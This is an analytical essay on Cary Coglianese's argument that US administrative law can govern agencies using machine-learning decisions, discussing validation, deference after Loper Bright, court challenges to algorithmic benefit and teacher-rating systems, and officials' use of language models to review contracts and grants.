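# Cary Coglianese's "Administrative Law in the Automated State" (Daedalus, 2021)

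## What does the essay argue, and what kind of government does it foresee?

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Cary Coglianese argues that existing American administrative law, which controls how government agencies use their power, is largely able to govern agencies that have handed many of their decisions to machines. He thinks machines might even serve the law's purposes better than officials have. But he worries that such a government could lose the human empathy that people need from it when the stakes are high. Coglianese teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he runs the Penn Program on Regulation. The essay appeared in the Summer 2021 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet edited the issue, which was about the administrative state.

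### Agencies, officials and algorithms

An agency is a government body, such as the Social Security Administration, that carries out statutes using power delegated by the legislature. In adjudication, it decides individual cases, such as whether a claimant is too disabled to work. In rulemaking, it issues general rules that bind the public, such as a limit on what factories may discharge into rivers. In enforcement, it detects and pursues violations. No agency can inspect every restaurant or audit every taxpayer, so enforcement includes choosing whom to inspect or audit.

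Voters do not elect the officials who do this work, and statutes rarely settle every question it raises. Officials therefore have discretion, and administrative law developed largely to limit it. Coglianese describes this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which people who act on someone else's behalf may follow their own interests or slack off, and whoever gave them the job cannot watch them all the time. Under Section 706 of the U.S. Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside agency action as arbitrary and capricious if the agency has not reasoned adequately. The constitutional guarantee of procedural due process entitles people to fair procedure before government takes away their liberty or property, including some benefits. Lawyers developed these remedies for human decision-makers, who have motives and can be made to explain them.

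A machine learning algorithm fits that picture badly. In older statistical work an analyst picks the factors that go into a formula, and the formula might look like this:

score = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × years of heavy labor + b₃ × number of hospital stays

The data determine the values of the b's, and anyone can then see from b₂ how much heavy labor counts. With machine learning, people supply records of past cases and a mathematical objective, such as making as few wrong predictions as possible. The program then searches the data for the patterns that best achieve it. Nobody chooses the weight of each factor, and often a factor has no single weight, because hospital stays, for example, may matter a lot in combination with one factor and hardly at all with another.

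Coglianese says that data scientists understand the goals and general properties of a machine-learning program but have trouble explaining why it produced a particular forecast. Its results also don't usually support the causal statements agencies use to defend their decisions, of the form "X is justified because it causes Y". For these reasons, such programs are often called "black boxes".

### The argument in outline

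Coglianese argues that agencies can use black-box systems and still give the reasons the law requires. He considers the objection that they cannot, and thinks it fails "on even a modest degree of additional reflection". Courts have never asked agencies for complete transparency. An agency can describe its system's purpose and how it generally works, and can show that it performs as intended through validation, which means testing it against known outcomes or human decisions. He thinks this is enough to satisfy the law without transforming it.

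Coglianese also makes a more ambitious claim, that responsible automation could deliver more expert judgment and democratic accountability than human bureaucracies do. Administrative law has long been meant to secure both. The automated state would then be the "culmination" of administrative law's long-standing goal, the neutral administration of tasks the legislature has delegated.

Coglianese thinks existing law falls short at the third step. A government could be smart, accountable and fair, and still give a person in serious trouble nobody to talk to. He suggests that courts consider a right to human empathy but avoid recognizing a right to a human decision.

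Coglianese's claim about existing law is a reading of cases that anyone can check, and he is confident that it will "almost certainly be possible" for agencies to justify what their systems produce. His claim about better government depends on a demanding condition, which is that automation be "responsible." By this he means that agencies have properly trained, audited and validated their systems, and that the systems match what the legislature asked for and do the job better than before. Someone could accept this claim and still doubt that many agencies will meet the condition. The loss of empathy is a prediction, and he adds that human bureaucracies can be "cold and sterile" too.

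### What agencies were doing in 2021, and what he expected

Coglianese bases his forecast on a distinction between the front end and the back end of government. Over the previous quarter-century, agencies had moved the front end online, so that people applied for unemployment benefits or filed complaints through a website. Officials still made most of the decisions at the back end. Coglianese expects agencies to automate those decisions too over the next quarter-century.

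Coglianese's survey of algorithms already in use in 2021 covers all three kinds of agency work, though unevenly. In adjudication, several states had tools that helped decide who received Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. The Social Security Administration, whose disability process handles as many as 2.5 million claims a year, had tools to help its appeals judges oversee the quality of decisions. For rulemaking, agencies used algorithms to review public comments on proposed rules. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, used an AI tool to sort and analyze 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, according to a companion paper, Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022).

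The most varied uses were in enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Internal Revenue Service looked for fraud with algorithms, and states did the same in their unemployment insurance programs. Cities used automated systems to decide where to send health and building inspectors. Some local authorities used them to choose which reports of child abuse or neglect social workers should follow up. Police departments sent patrols to places where a program predicted crime and used facial recognition to identify suspects.

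Almost all of this is sorting, flagging and ranking, and Coglianese notes that human officials remained involved to some extent in most cases. But he thinks the United States is "perhaps only a few decades away" from an administrative state that operates on automated systems. His main example is a disability program in which the system would import a claimant's electronic medical records, process them, and determine whether the claimant meets "a specified probability threshold". The agency would pay if the estimated probability that the claimant qualifies is at or above that threshold.

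If the threshold t is 0.5, a claimant whose estimated probability of qualifying is 0.6 gets benefits, but if t is 0.8, that claimant gets none. Raising t means refusing more people who qualify, and lowering it means paying more people who don't. Choosing t is therefore a policy decision. Officials now make that decision case by case without writing it down, and Coglianese does not say who would make it in an automated system.

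Coglianese also offers little evidence for the date in his forecast. He points to the spread of government websites and to private companies that were automating the reading of chest X-rays and the granting of loans. eBay and PayPal had built systems that resolved customers' disputes without an employee's direct involvement. These examples make the forecast plausible, but they don't show how fast agencies were moving from tools that help an official to tools that replace one. In 2021, the Social Security Administration's tools were helping people check other people's work.

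Enforcement is also a central gap in the essay's picture of government. It is missing from the opening list of what agencies do ("granting licenses, issuing payments, adjudicating claims, and setting rules") and from Coglianese's summary of the future, "algorithmic adjudication and robotic rulemaking". Enforcement does appear in the survey and in an example about fining a food processor, but when he writes about hearings and empathy, he mostly has benefits claimants in mind.

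This is a little odd, given how much of the automation in his own survey helped agencies decide whom to investigate. Coglianese and Lai cite a 2018 estimate that machine learning could help environmental regulators find as many as 600 percent more violators of water pollution rules, just by better choosing which facilities to inspect. But a company that an algorithm picks for inspection usually gets no hearing or statement of reasons for the choice. The legal protections that Coglianese discusses mostly apply later, once the agency acts on what its inspectors found, so his assurance that existing law can handle automation applies less well to this use than to a disability claim.

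### The Estonian example

Coglianese turns to Estonia as a country that has gone further, and says the vision of an automated state "might best be exemplified today" there. Estonians vote, file taxes and apply for loans online, and a data exchange called X-Road links their records so that any authorized body can call them up immediately. Two of his other claims about Estonia do not hold up very well. He says that it has saved an estimated 2 percent of its GDP each year "by automating many of its bureaucratic processes", and that it was exploring an automated "judge" for small claims.

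The savings figure appears in a 2017 *New Yorker* article by Nathan Heller, which Coglianese cites for the Estonian project in general. In the passage, which the blog Organikos reprinted in *An Interesting Alternative To Ayn Rand’s Prescription For The Future* (2017), Heller writes that digitizing processes "reportedly" saves the state that much in salaries and expenses. Estonia's former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves liked to joke that this paid for the country's NATO-level defense spending. The Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that studies government, attributes the number to the Estonian government and explains it as working time saved, for example because people make fewer visits in person.

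The same organization estimates the time saved at about 820 working years annually. That is the labor of 820 people in a country of 1.3 million, and it is hard to see how it could equal 2 percent of GDP. The GDP figure more likely comes from a claim on the government's promotional site, e-Estonia, that digital signatures save each Estonian five working days a year. Five days are 2 percent of a 250-day working year, so the two figures may be the same estimate in different units. Either way, these are front-end savings from less paperwork and queuing, and we can infer little from them about what a government would gain by letting machines decide cases.

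The AI judge came from a story in *Wired* in March 2019. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the story misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the country's public sector. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for collecting debts, handled by a single department that dealt with around half of all civil cases. Its two machine learning projects at the time were for transcribing hearings and removing personal details from published judgments.

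The denial is slightly stronger than the current facts support. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's justice system, Estonian courts issue computer-generated payment orders for claims of up to €8,000, and creditors can enforce these like judgments. People still decide which court has jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the debtor. The official description of the procedure does not expressly tell the parties that a semi-automated system produces the initial decision. A machine therefore helps decide many small claims in Estonia, but it works from the parties' submissions in a procedure with a few fixed steps, which is quite different from reading a medical file and judging whether the patient can work.

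### Later versions

Coglianese has restated the argument several times for different readers. The Regulatory Review republished his short version for *Bloomberg Law*, which the university's news site Penn Today had summarized, in January 2022 as *Empathy in an Automated State*. The short version has no case law and adds the phrase "empathy workers" for civil servants whose job would be to listen. Its list of what government offices do ends with "enforcing rules" instead of the essay's "setting rules", though Coglianese doesn't discuss enforcement further. Its tone is also firmer, because empathy "could turn out to be missing" from a responsible automated state in the essay, but "would" in the short version.

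The fullest revision of the essay is a book chapter, *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023). It is the first chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Synergies and Safeguards*, the third part of the collection *Money, Power, and AI*, which Cambridge University Press published online on November 16, 2023. Coglianese calls the chapter "a modified and edited version" of the essay in its opening note. Most of the changes are in vocabulary, such as replacing "machine learning algorithms" with "AI and ADM tools" (ADM stands for automated decision-making).

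Although ChatGPT had been public for almost a year by then, the chapter still discusses AI that makes forecasts from data. Its argument does not involve large language models, the general-purpose systems that generate text in reply to a prompt. The passage on Estonia, including the robot judge, is unchanged 21 months after the ministry's statement.

The Regulatory Review published an abridgement, *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, in March 2024. It leaves out Estonia and the survey of current uses. The forecast changes slightly, with the automated state now "perhaps at most a few decades away" and operating "largely" on automated systems. On due process, the abridgement changes the essay's claim that existing principles "will fall short" to "may fall short". The core argument remained the same as in 2021 through all of these versions.

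## Can an agency justify a decision by an algorithm it cannot fully explain?

Coglianese thinks it can, because the law has never required complete transparency. He mainly compares such algorithms to the physical instruments that officials already rely on.

### The thermometer

Suppose an agency fines a food processor for failing to keep perishable food cool, based on a thermometer reading. The agency has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but no official has to explain how it works. Courts have long accepted this kind of proof for physical machines, and Coglianese wants them to treat algorithms the same way.

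The agency would then have to give a fairly short explanation that describes the type of algorithm, discloses its objective, and shows that it met that objective at least as well as the current process does. For a disability program, the explanation might read: "We used a program that learns from past claims. Its objective was to predict whether a panel of experienced judges would find the claimant unable to work. In tests, its predictions matched such panels' findings more often than our staff's decisions did."

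Coglianese expects courts to accept decisions based on algorithms that agencies cannot fully explain, because judges usually defer to agencies on technical matters. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted a nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would release no radiation. It told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science within its own field. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989, though the essay's note says 2011), a dispute about a dam, the Court again deferred to an agency on a technical question. Lower courts have since upheld agencies' use of complex algorithms, though not yet of machine learning.

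The deference has limits, which Coglianese takes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). There the Court rejected a decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not properly considered keeping the airbags. By the same standard, an agency would have to describe and validate its automated system and also show that it had carefully considered the key design options. The probability threshold for paying a disability claim looks like a key design option, so an agency that chose 0.8 over 0.5 should have to say why.

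An agency can justify relying on a thermometer more easily than relying on an algorithm, for two reasons. Anyone can check a thermometer against melting ice, but the best available benchmark for "too disabled to work" is the judgment of other people. A thermometer also supplies just one fact, and the food processor can compare that reading with the limit in the rule to see why it has to pay. A disability algorithm would supply the conclusion itself.

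### What a validation test can prove

In an endnote, Coglianese describes how an agency could validate an algorithm before giving up the human process. The agency would pick cases at random, have officials and the algorithm decide each one separately, and ask panels of human experts to look at the cases where the two disagree.

In a hypothetical example, officials and an algorithm each decide the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 150. Experts side with the algorithm in 90 of these and with the officials in 60. Nobody has examined the other 850, so c stands for the unknown number of those that both sides decided correctly.

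| | Claims | Algorithm correct | Officials correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reach the same result | 850 | c | c |
| Experts side with the algorithm | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Experts side with the officials | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | c + 90 | c + 60 |

Subtracting one total from the other cancels c, so its value doesn't matter. If the experts are right, the algorithm makes 30 more correct decisions per 1,000 claims than the officials do. Some of that gap could be due to chance in which claims the agency drew, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to about 54. This is still decent evidence that the algorithm is better than the officials, and few agencies have evidence as good that a new training course works.

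The test doesn't measure how often either of them is right. The algorithm would be right 94 percent of the time if all 850 shared decisions were correct and 84 percent of the time if 100 of them were wrong, but the test results would be the same in both cases. Shared errors are a worry when an algorithm has learned from officials' past decisions, since it may have learned their mistakes too. An agency could deal with this by also sending the experts a random sample of the 850, without telling them who had decided what.

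The test also doesn't give any claimant a reason for the decision. Someone whose claim fails learns that the system does better than officials on average, but can't tell from this whether theirs is one of the 60 claims that the officials got right and the algorithm got wrong.

### Bell's objection

Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, was much less optimistic about the same question in the same issue of *Daedalus*. Bell (2021) argues in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that opaque algorithms threaten three principles of administrative law: agencies should judge people individually by criteria announced in advance, their rules should have some rational connection between means and end, and outsiders should be able to review their decisions.

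Bell accepts that algorithms are very good at prediction and that some agency decisions are predictions. The last step of a Social Security disability decision, for example, asks whether someone with the claimant's limitations could find enough suitable jobs in the national economy. But other decisions are about what happened. If a screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time, "blue" is a good guess for tomorrow, but to find out whether it was blue at 9:33 last night, we should ask anyone who was looking at it.

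Bell's argument about announced criteria relies on *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998). The National Labor Relations Board's stated rule let an employer stop bargaining with a union if it had a reasonable doubt that most workers still supported the union. In practice, the Board made employers prove that the support was gone. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another, however consistently it does so. Bell thinks a machine-learning system does this, because it derives its own standard from the data and applies it without revealing it. This is a good objection to relying on validation alone, since an algorithm could match the experts' results nearly every time while using a standard that the agency never announced and couldn't lawfully adopt.

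Bell's example for means and ends is a licensing rule for long-haul truck drivers. Suppose an algorithm finds that accidents correlate with drivers' credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse, and the agency publishes a rule denying licenses on that basis. Bell expects courts to strike down the rule unless the agency can offer some intuitive or causal link to dangerous driving. Many safe drivers would lose their work over things that have nothing to do with how they drive, and others would try to improve their credit scores instead of their driving. The public's right to comment on proposed rules wouldn't help much, because commenters would have to show that the correlation was a coincidence or find its cause themselves.

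Bell notes that he disagrees here with a 2017 article by Coglianese and David Lehr. Neither side could cite a ruling on such a rule, so they disagree about what courts would do. But if Bell is right about the published rule, it would be strange for the law to let an agency use the same correlation as long as it stayed inside a black-box algorithm.

### Two cases that claimants won

Courts had already heard challenges to algorithmic decisions by 2021. The two best-known cases did not involve machine learning, and they concerned constitutional due process because the federal Administrative Procedure Act did not apply to the defendants, a state and a school district.

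In Idaho, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received Medicaid services at home under individual budgets, which a simple software tool calculated. For one woman, the tool started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through a list of similar adjustments. According to Courthouse News Service, the claimants' complaint said that the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42 percent without explanation.

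The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), found the tool unreliable enough to violate due process. The state had begun with 3,512 records, but so many were wrong or incomplete (one listed a budget of $24 million) that it built the tool from 733. Its own staff estimated that 10 to 15 percent of participants got inadequate budgets. When officials still reviewed budgets by hand on request, they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed, though the people who asked presumably had the strongest complaints. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low. The judge wrote that "averages do not negate specifics" in rejecting the state's argument that the average participant spent less than the tool allowed.

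The court ordered the state to plan regular testing of the tool and to write down the standards it used on appeal. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), an earlier appeals court ruling in the case had kept the cuts on hold because the state had not given people proper notice of why their budgets had gone down, so nobody could prepare an answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) then opened most of the tool's data and methods to inspection. But according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had still not put a fair system in place by 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed things up.

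In the Houston case, the school district rated teachers with a "value-added" score, which compared their students' progress on standardized tests with the state average. The district wanted to remove most teachers with low scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the district nor the teachers could see how the calculation worked.

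In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claim. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over urine tests that showed cocaine, and the laboratory had destroyed the samples. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough, even with a chance to question its director, because the controllers could not have the samples retested. The Houston judge thought the teachers' position was worse, because a second laboratory can retest urine, but even the teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher would, could not reproduce a score.

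Unlike a company that can contest a fine with its own thermometer, the Houston teachers had no independent way to check the algorithm's results. The district had given them roughly the general explanation that Coglianese describes, except for the validation, which the two sides disputed. The court did not think this was enough for people who stood to lose their jobs.

Yet the same judge dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational. The teachers' expert had conceded that the scores correlated with effectiveness, as measured by test results, and the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The judge let the due process claim go forward. Where a policy of dismissing teachers over secret scores denies them due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the company's trade secrets alone. The parties settled later that year, before the claim was decided. The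 American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, since the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standard.

I think Coglianese can accommodate the Houston case more easily than the Idaho one. The problem in Houston was secrecy, which an agency can avoid by owning its model and letting people rerun it on corrected data, even if nobody can explain the weights. Idaho's notices failed because they did not give the reason a budget had gone down, and an agency using a black box may not know the reason. It could perhaps rerun the model with one entry changed at a time and report which change made the difference. We can't tell from either case whether a court would accept that as a reason.

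### Deference after *Loper Bright*

The law on judicial deference has changed greatly since Coglianese wrote that he expected judges to defer to agencies. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Coglianese had called *Chevron*'s future "uncertain at best", and his argument about algorithms depends on a different kind of deference. The *Loper Bright* majority said that the Administrative Procedure Act "does mandate" deferential review of agencies' policymaking and factfinding, as The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* points out.

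The Court showed this a year later in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway for Utah crude oil. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The justices reversed that decision 8–0, holding that the regulator was owed "substantial judicial deference", according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the opinion repeats the "most deferential" language for predictive and scientific judgments. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, remarks drily that sweeping deference had become a bedrock principle "all of a sudden".

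This helps Coglianese, but perhaps less than it seems to. *Baltimore Gas*, *Marsh* and *Seven County* all arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study environmental effects before they act. None was about whether one person gets a benefit. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the Court's reasoning depends on the Act being purely procedural, and that the final decision must still be "reasonable and reasonably explained".

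*Loper Bright* could also affect how courts review algorithms in a way the essay didn't anticipate. Building a system to decide disability claims requires turning the statute's definition of disability into a mathematical objective, which partly involves interpreting the statute. Unless Congress had left that choice to the agency, a court would now judge for itself whether the objective matches the law, and would defer to the agency only on how well the algorithm achieves that objective.

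### Language models and one-off decisions

The essay addresses the concern that machines produce answers without reasons. Large language models produce reasons easily, but those reasons may have little basis. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, an early 2026 post for a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, Coglianese compared such models to a taxi driver with a confident opinion on everything.

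Coglianese's main example is the national air quality standard for ozone. He got a recommendation from ChatGPT that the Environmental Protection Agency lower it from 70 parts per billion to 60, with plausible grounds. He says the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit on that basis alone. We can validate a tool that decides thousands of similar claims by counting how often it is right, but we can't do that here because the agency basically sets one national standard per pollutant. The agency would have to compare the health effects and other consequences of several possible limits, as it does already.

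The difficulty doesn't depend on how often models make mistakes, so better models alone won't remove it. Officials have no measured success rate on ozone standards either. The law requires them to provide analysis instead, and Coglianese would require the same of an answer from ChatGPT.

His example of what can go wrong is a review of veterans' health contracts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Its staff asked a language model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The model apparently included some contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend acting on its output.

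Some officials have wanted to go much further. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, written for the same blog series, Ascher and Lewis describe a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It allotted 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. The mass rescissions did not happen on schedule. But Ascher and Lewis also cite reports that senior Transportation Department officials planned to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules in minutes or even seconds. In July 2026, Newhouse reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

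Ascher and Lewis, who work at the legal policy group Governing for Impact, propose minimum standards. An agency that uses a language model to make a rule should explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it validated the output and why it trusts the results. Coglianese would agree with most of this, and both pieces quote the same appeals court's insistence that responsibility for policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer". But Ascher and Lewis also think the law plausibly requires officials to do some of the thinking themselves: they must consider the evidence and significant comments, and stay open to changing their minds. A rule could then be unlawful because nobody at the agency had deliberated, even if the model's analysis was excellent. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how much human work would be enough.

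Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, makes a similar argument about individual cases. Nevada planned to have a Google AI tool draft rulings on unemployment appeals, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee checking and signing each one. A court can't substitute its own judgment on the facts for the referee's, so if the referee signs without checking, the tool's factual errors might never be corrected. Deference makes sense when someone with expertise has examined the case, which might not happen under this arrangement.

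Coglianese also writes that if an agency has a tool that validation has shown to be better than its officials, deliberately failing to use it "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious". This goes well beyond the essay, where he said only that agencies may use such tools, and he names no case in which a court has held it. I doubt that it is almost certain. In the invented test above, an agency might reasonably keep its officials and accept 30 more errors per 1,000 claims, because officials can tell people why they lost. The claim is weaker still for enforcement, where courts have mostly let agencies choose whom to pursue. An environmental regulator that kept picking factories to inspect by hunch, with a much better algorithm available, would probably never have to defend that choice in court.

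## Would automation make government more expert, accountable and fair?

Coglianese thinks automation could make government more expert, accountable and fair, as long as agencies automate responsibly. In his view, an algorithm only has to be better than the officials who do the job now, so evidence that officials decide badly counts in its favor. The essay has more evidence of officials deciding badly than of government algorithms doing well.

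### Expertise

Coglianese's example of an algorithm that outperforms experts is one the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict which veterans are at higher risk of suicide and need more urgent care. He writes that the department chose it because it was "smarter than even experienced psychiatrists". His source is a November 2020 *New York Times* article in which one of the department's psychiatrists says trained experts are "no good" at identifying people who are truly at high risk.

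This evidence is about prediction, and even a very good algorithm for predicting a rare event is wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and that an algorithm flags 1,000 patients, including 6 of those 30. A random 1,000 would include 0.3 of them on average, so the algorithm does 20 times better than chance and may well beat a psychiatrist. But it misses 24 of the 30 deaths, and 994 of the 1,000 patients it flags will not die by suicide that year.

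Those 994 false alarms do little harm if each leads to a call from a clinician, but an agency using a fraud detector with the same record would accuse 994 innocent people. Even much better forecasts may not make an agency better at its job, since whether the veterans' algorithm saves lives also depends on what clinicians do with the list and whether their treatment works.

As evidence that human decisions are inconsistent, Coglianese cites a 2011 study by TRAC, a Syracuse University research center that analyzes government data. The study looked at the 15 most active judges in one Social Security office, who decide appeals from people refused disability benefits. The share of claims they granted ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 90 percent. Three judges granted no more than 30 percent, and three others granted more than 70 percent.

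Luck can't explain a range like that. If half of all claimants deserved to win and each judge decided 400 claims drawn at random, nearly all the judges would grant between 45 and 55 percent. The judges could still have received different kinds of claims, which would explain some of the gap. Coglianese says in an endnote that the Social Security Administration "sharply disputed aspects of this study", but he doesn't say which. One also can't tell from a single office how common such gaps are.

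If the claims were similar, though, a judge who grants 10 percent and a judge who grants 90 percent can't both be right, and a claimant's income depends on which of them gets the file. An algorithm would give identical answers to people with identical records. This is probably the essay's best argument for automating disability decisions, but it only supports automation as a way to make decisions consistent, and a system that refused every claim would also be consistent. An algorithm trained on these judges' decisions would learn some blend of the strict and the lenient ones, and we can't tell from the grant rates whether that blend is correct.

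The law professors Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, raise a different problem, that an agency may lose its own expertise when it automates. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed. Hoping to save money, it hired a software company to build an algorithm to do this instead. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. They and their partners had missed errors that the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to find them.

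Calo and Citron argue that Congress and state legislatures give agencies power because the world is too complicated for legislators to manage in detail. An agency that relies on a system it doesn't understand has given up the expertise that justified its power. They think this is a more fundamental problem than the usual worry about claimants' rights, because it weakens the case for having agencies at all.

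Coglianese could reply that Arkansas never properly tested its system, and that an agency whose decisions are accurate is expert in the way that matters. Calo and Citron accept that agencies can use technology, but want them to choose tools that strengthen the reasons for having agencies. The remaining dispute is whether a system can be expert on an agency's behalf when nobody there could do the work.

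I don't think automation can make government more expert over time, because the validation test that Coglianese proposes needs experienced officials and a panel of experts. An agency that replaces its disability examiners with software can run this test on its first system. Ten years later, when medicine and the job market have changed and the system needs replacing, the agency may have nobody left to run the test with.

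### Accountability

The accountability claim is less intuitive, since government by machine doesn't sound much like government by the people. Coglianese starts from the principal-agent problem, which is that any of an agency's thousands of officials may put their own interests, such as their careers, ahead of the agency's goals. Some may also favor the industry they regulate (what political scientists call capture) or take bribes. A program has no such interests and is built to follow whatever objective its designers gave it in every case.

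Under the Constitution's nondelegation doctrine, Congress can delegate lawmaking power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have accepted very vague ones. An algorithm's mathematical objective has to be precise, and Coglianese thinks this could create more demand for clear statutes than any revival of the doctrine would.

For example, the statute behind the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums, authorizes support for work of "substantial scholarly and cultural significance". A panel of scholars can apply that phrase, but an algorithm needs a measurable outcome to predict. It could use past reviews to predict the score a project would receive, or it could predict how often other scholars would cite the work or how many people would visit the exhibition. The agency would fund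 different projects depending on which outcome it chose.

Congress might respond by saying which it wants. But legislators often write vaguely because they couldn't agree on anything more exact, and an agency or its contractor can then pick a measure itself. This moves discretion from many officials to a few designers, who make one choice that applies to everyone. That can still be an improvement, because an outsider can inspect one written objective far more easily than the habits of a thousand officials. But a company that wants gentler inspections also has fewer people to influence.

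Coglianese says that algorithms pose no risk of capture and corruption as long as their designers answer to the public and the objectives are free of self-interest and fit the legislation. These conditions make the claim nearly true by definition, because they assume away capture of the designers and the objectives, which is where it would now happen.

The history of simpler systems suggests that the second condition is hard to meet even when nobody acts in bad faith. Calo and Citron describe Colorado's benefits system, which didn't use machine learning but applied more than 900 coded rules that had never gone through public comment. Programmers got some of them wrong. The system ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorized, and it denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions in violation of state law. It also made staff ask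 applicants whether they were beggars. A programmer's misreading of the law can harm everyone in the state whom the rule covers, rather than the people on one caseworker's caseload, until someone notices and corrects the code.

### Fairness

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits how far government can treat people differently because of race, sex and similar traits. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), people challenging a policy because it hurts one race more must show that the government meant to discriminate. Courts are much stricter when government openly classifies people by race. Coglianese thinks government algorithms may well survive equal protection challenges unless there is separate evidence of animus, meaning hostility toward a group.

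Coglianese thinks this holds even if an agency includes race or sex in the data. Suppose the algorithm's objective is to predict who is unable to work. Nobody chooses how much weight race gets, and he says that as long as the objective doesn't mention race, it will be "hard, if not impossible" to show that race determined any particular outcome.

Detecting bias in an algorithm may be easier than Coglianese suggests. Changing one entry and rerunning the model might give a claimant a reason for a refusal, and if the entry is race, it would also test for bias. If the refusal becomes an award, race made the difference in that case. The test would miss subtler bias, such as a model using zip code as a proxy for race. But we can't rerun a human judge's decision with only the claimant's race changed, and this is the best support for Coglianese's other claim about fairness, that bias is easier to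 remove from code than from people.

An agency could remove it by changing what the algorithm tries to minimize, for example to:

share of wrong decisions + λ × gap between racial groups in wrongful refusals

The number λ sets how much accuracy the agency will give up to close the gap. When λ is zero, the algorithm doesn't take the gap into account, and a higher λ gives more weight to closing it. Coglianese cites technical work suggesting that agencies can sometimes make such adjustments without losing much accuracy.

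This objective, however, mentions race. Coglianese's argument that an agency could survive an equal protection challenge depends on an objective that doesn't, so an agency that follows his advice on correcting bias could lose the legal protection he describes. Some corrections avoid the problem, such as dropping an input that mostly reflects past discrimination. The essay doesn't discuss which corrections would be lawful.

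Coglianese cites studies suggesting that certain Black applicants for disability benefits did worse than white applicants, and he counts this against human judges. But an algorithm trained on those judges' awards would learn from the same disparities. He recognizes the danger of biased data in general, but to avoid it here, an agency would need a better measure of who is really disabled than the judges' awards.

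### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), an association of scholarly organizations, sued along with other groups and individual scholars. Judge McMahon in New York ruled for them in May 2026. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how the government chose which grants to end.

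New executive orders required agencies to stop funding "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the endowment's staff had rated its grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review, but neither read the grant applications. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". For grants that the staff had not connected with DEI, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

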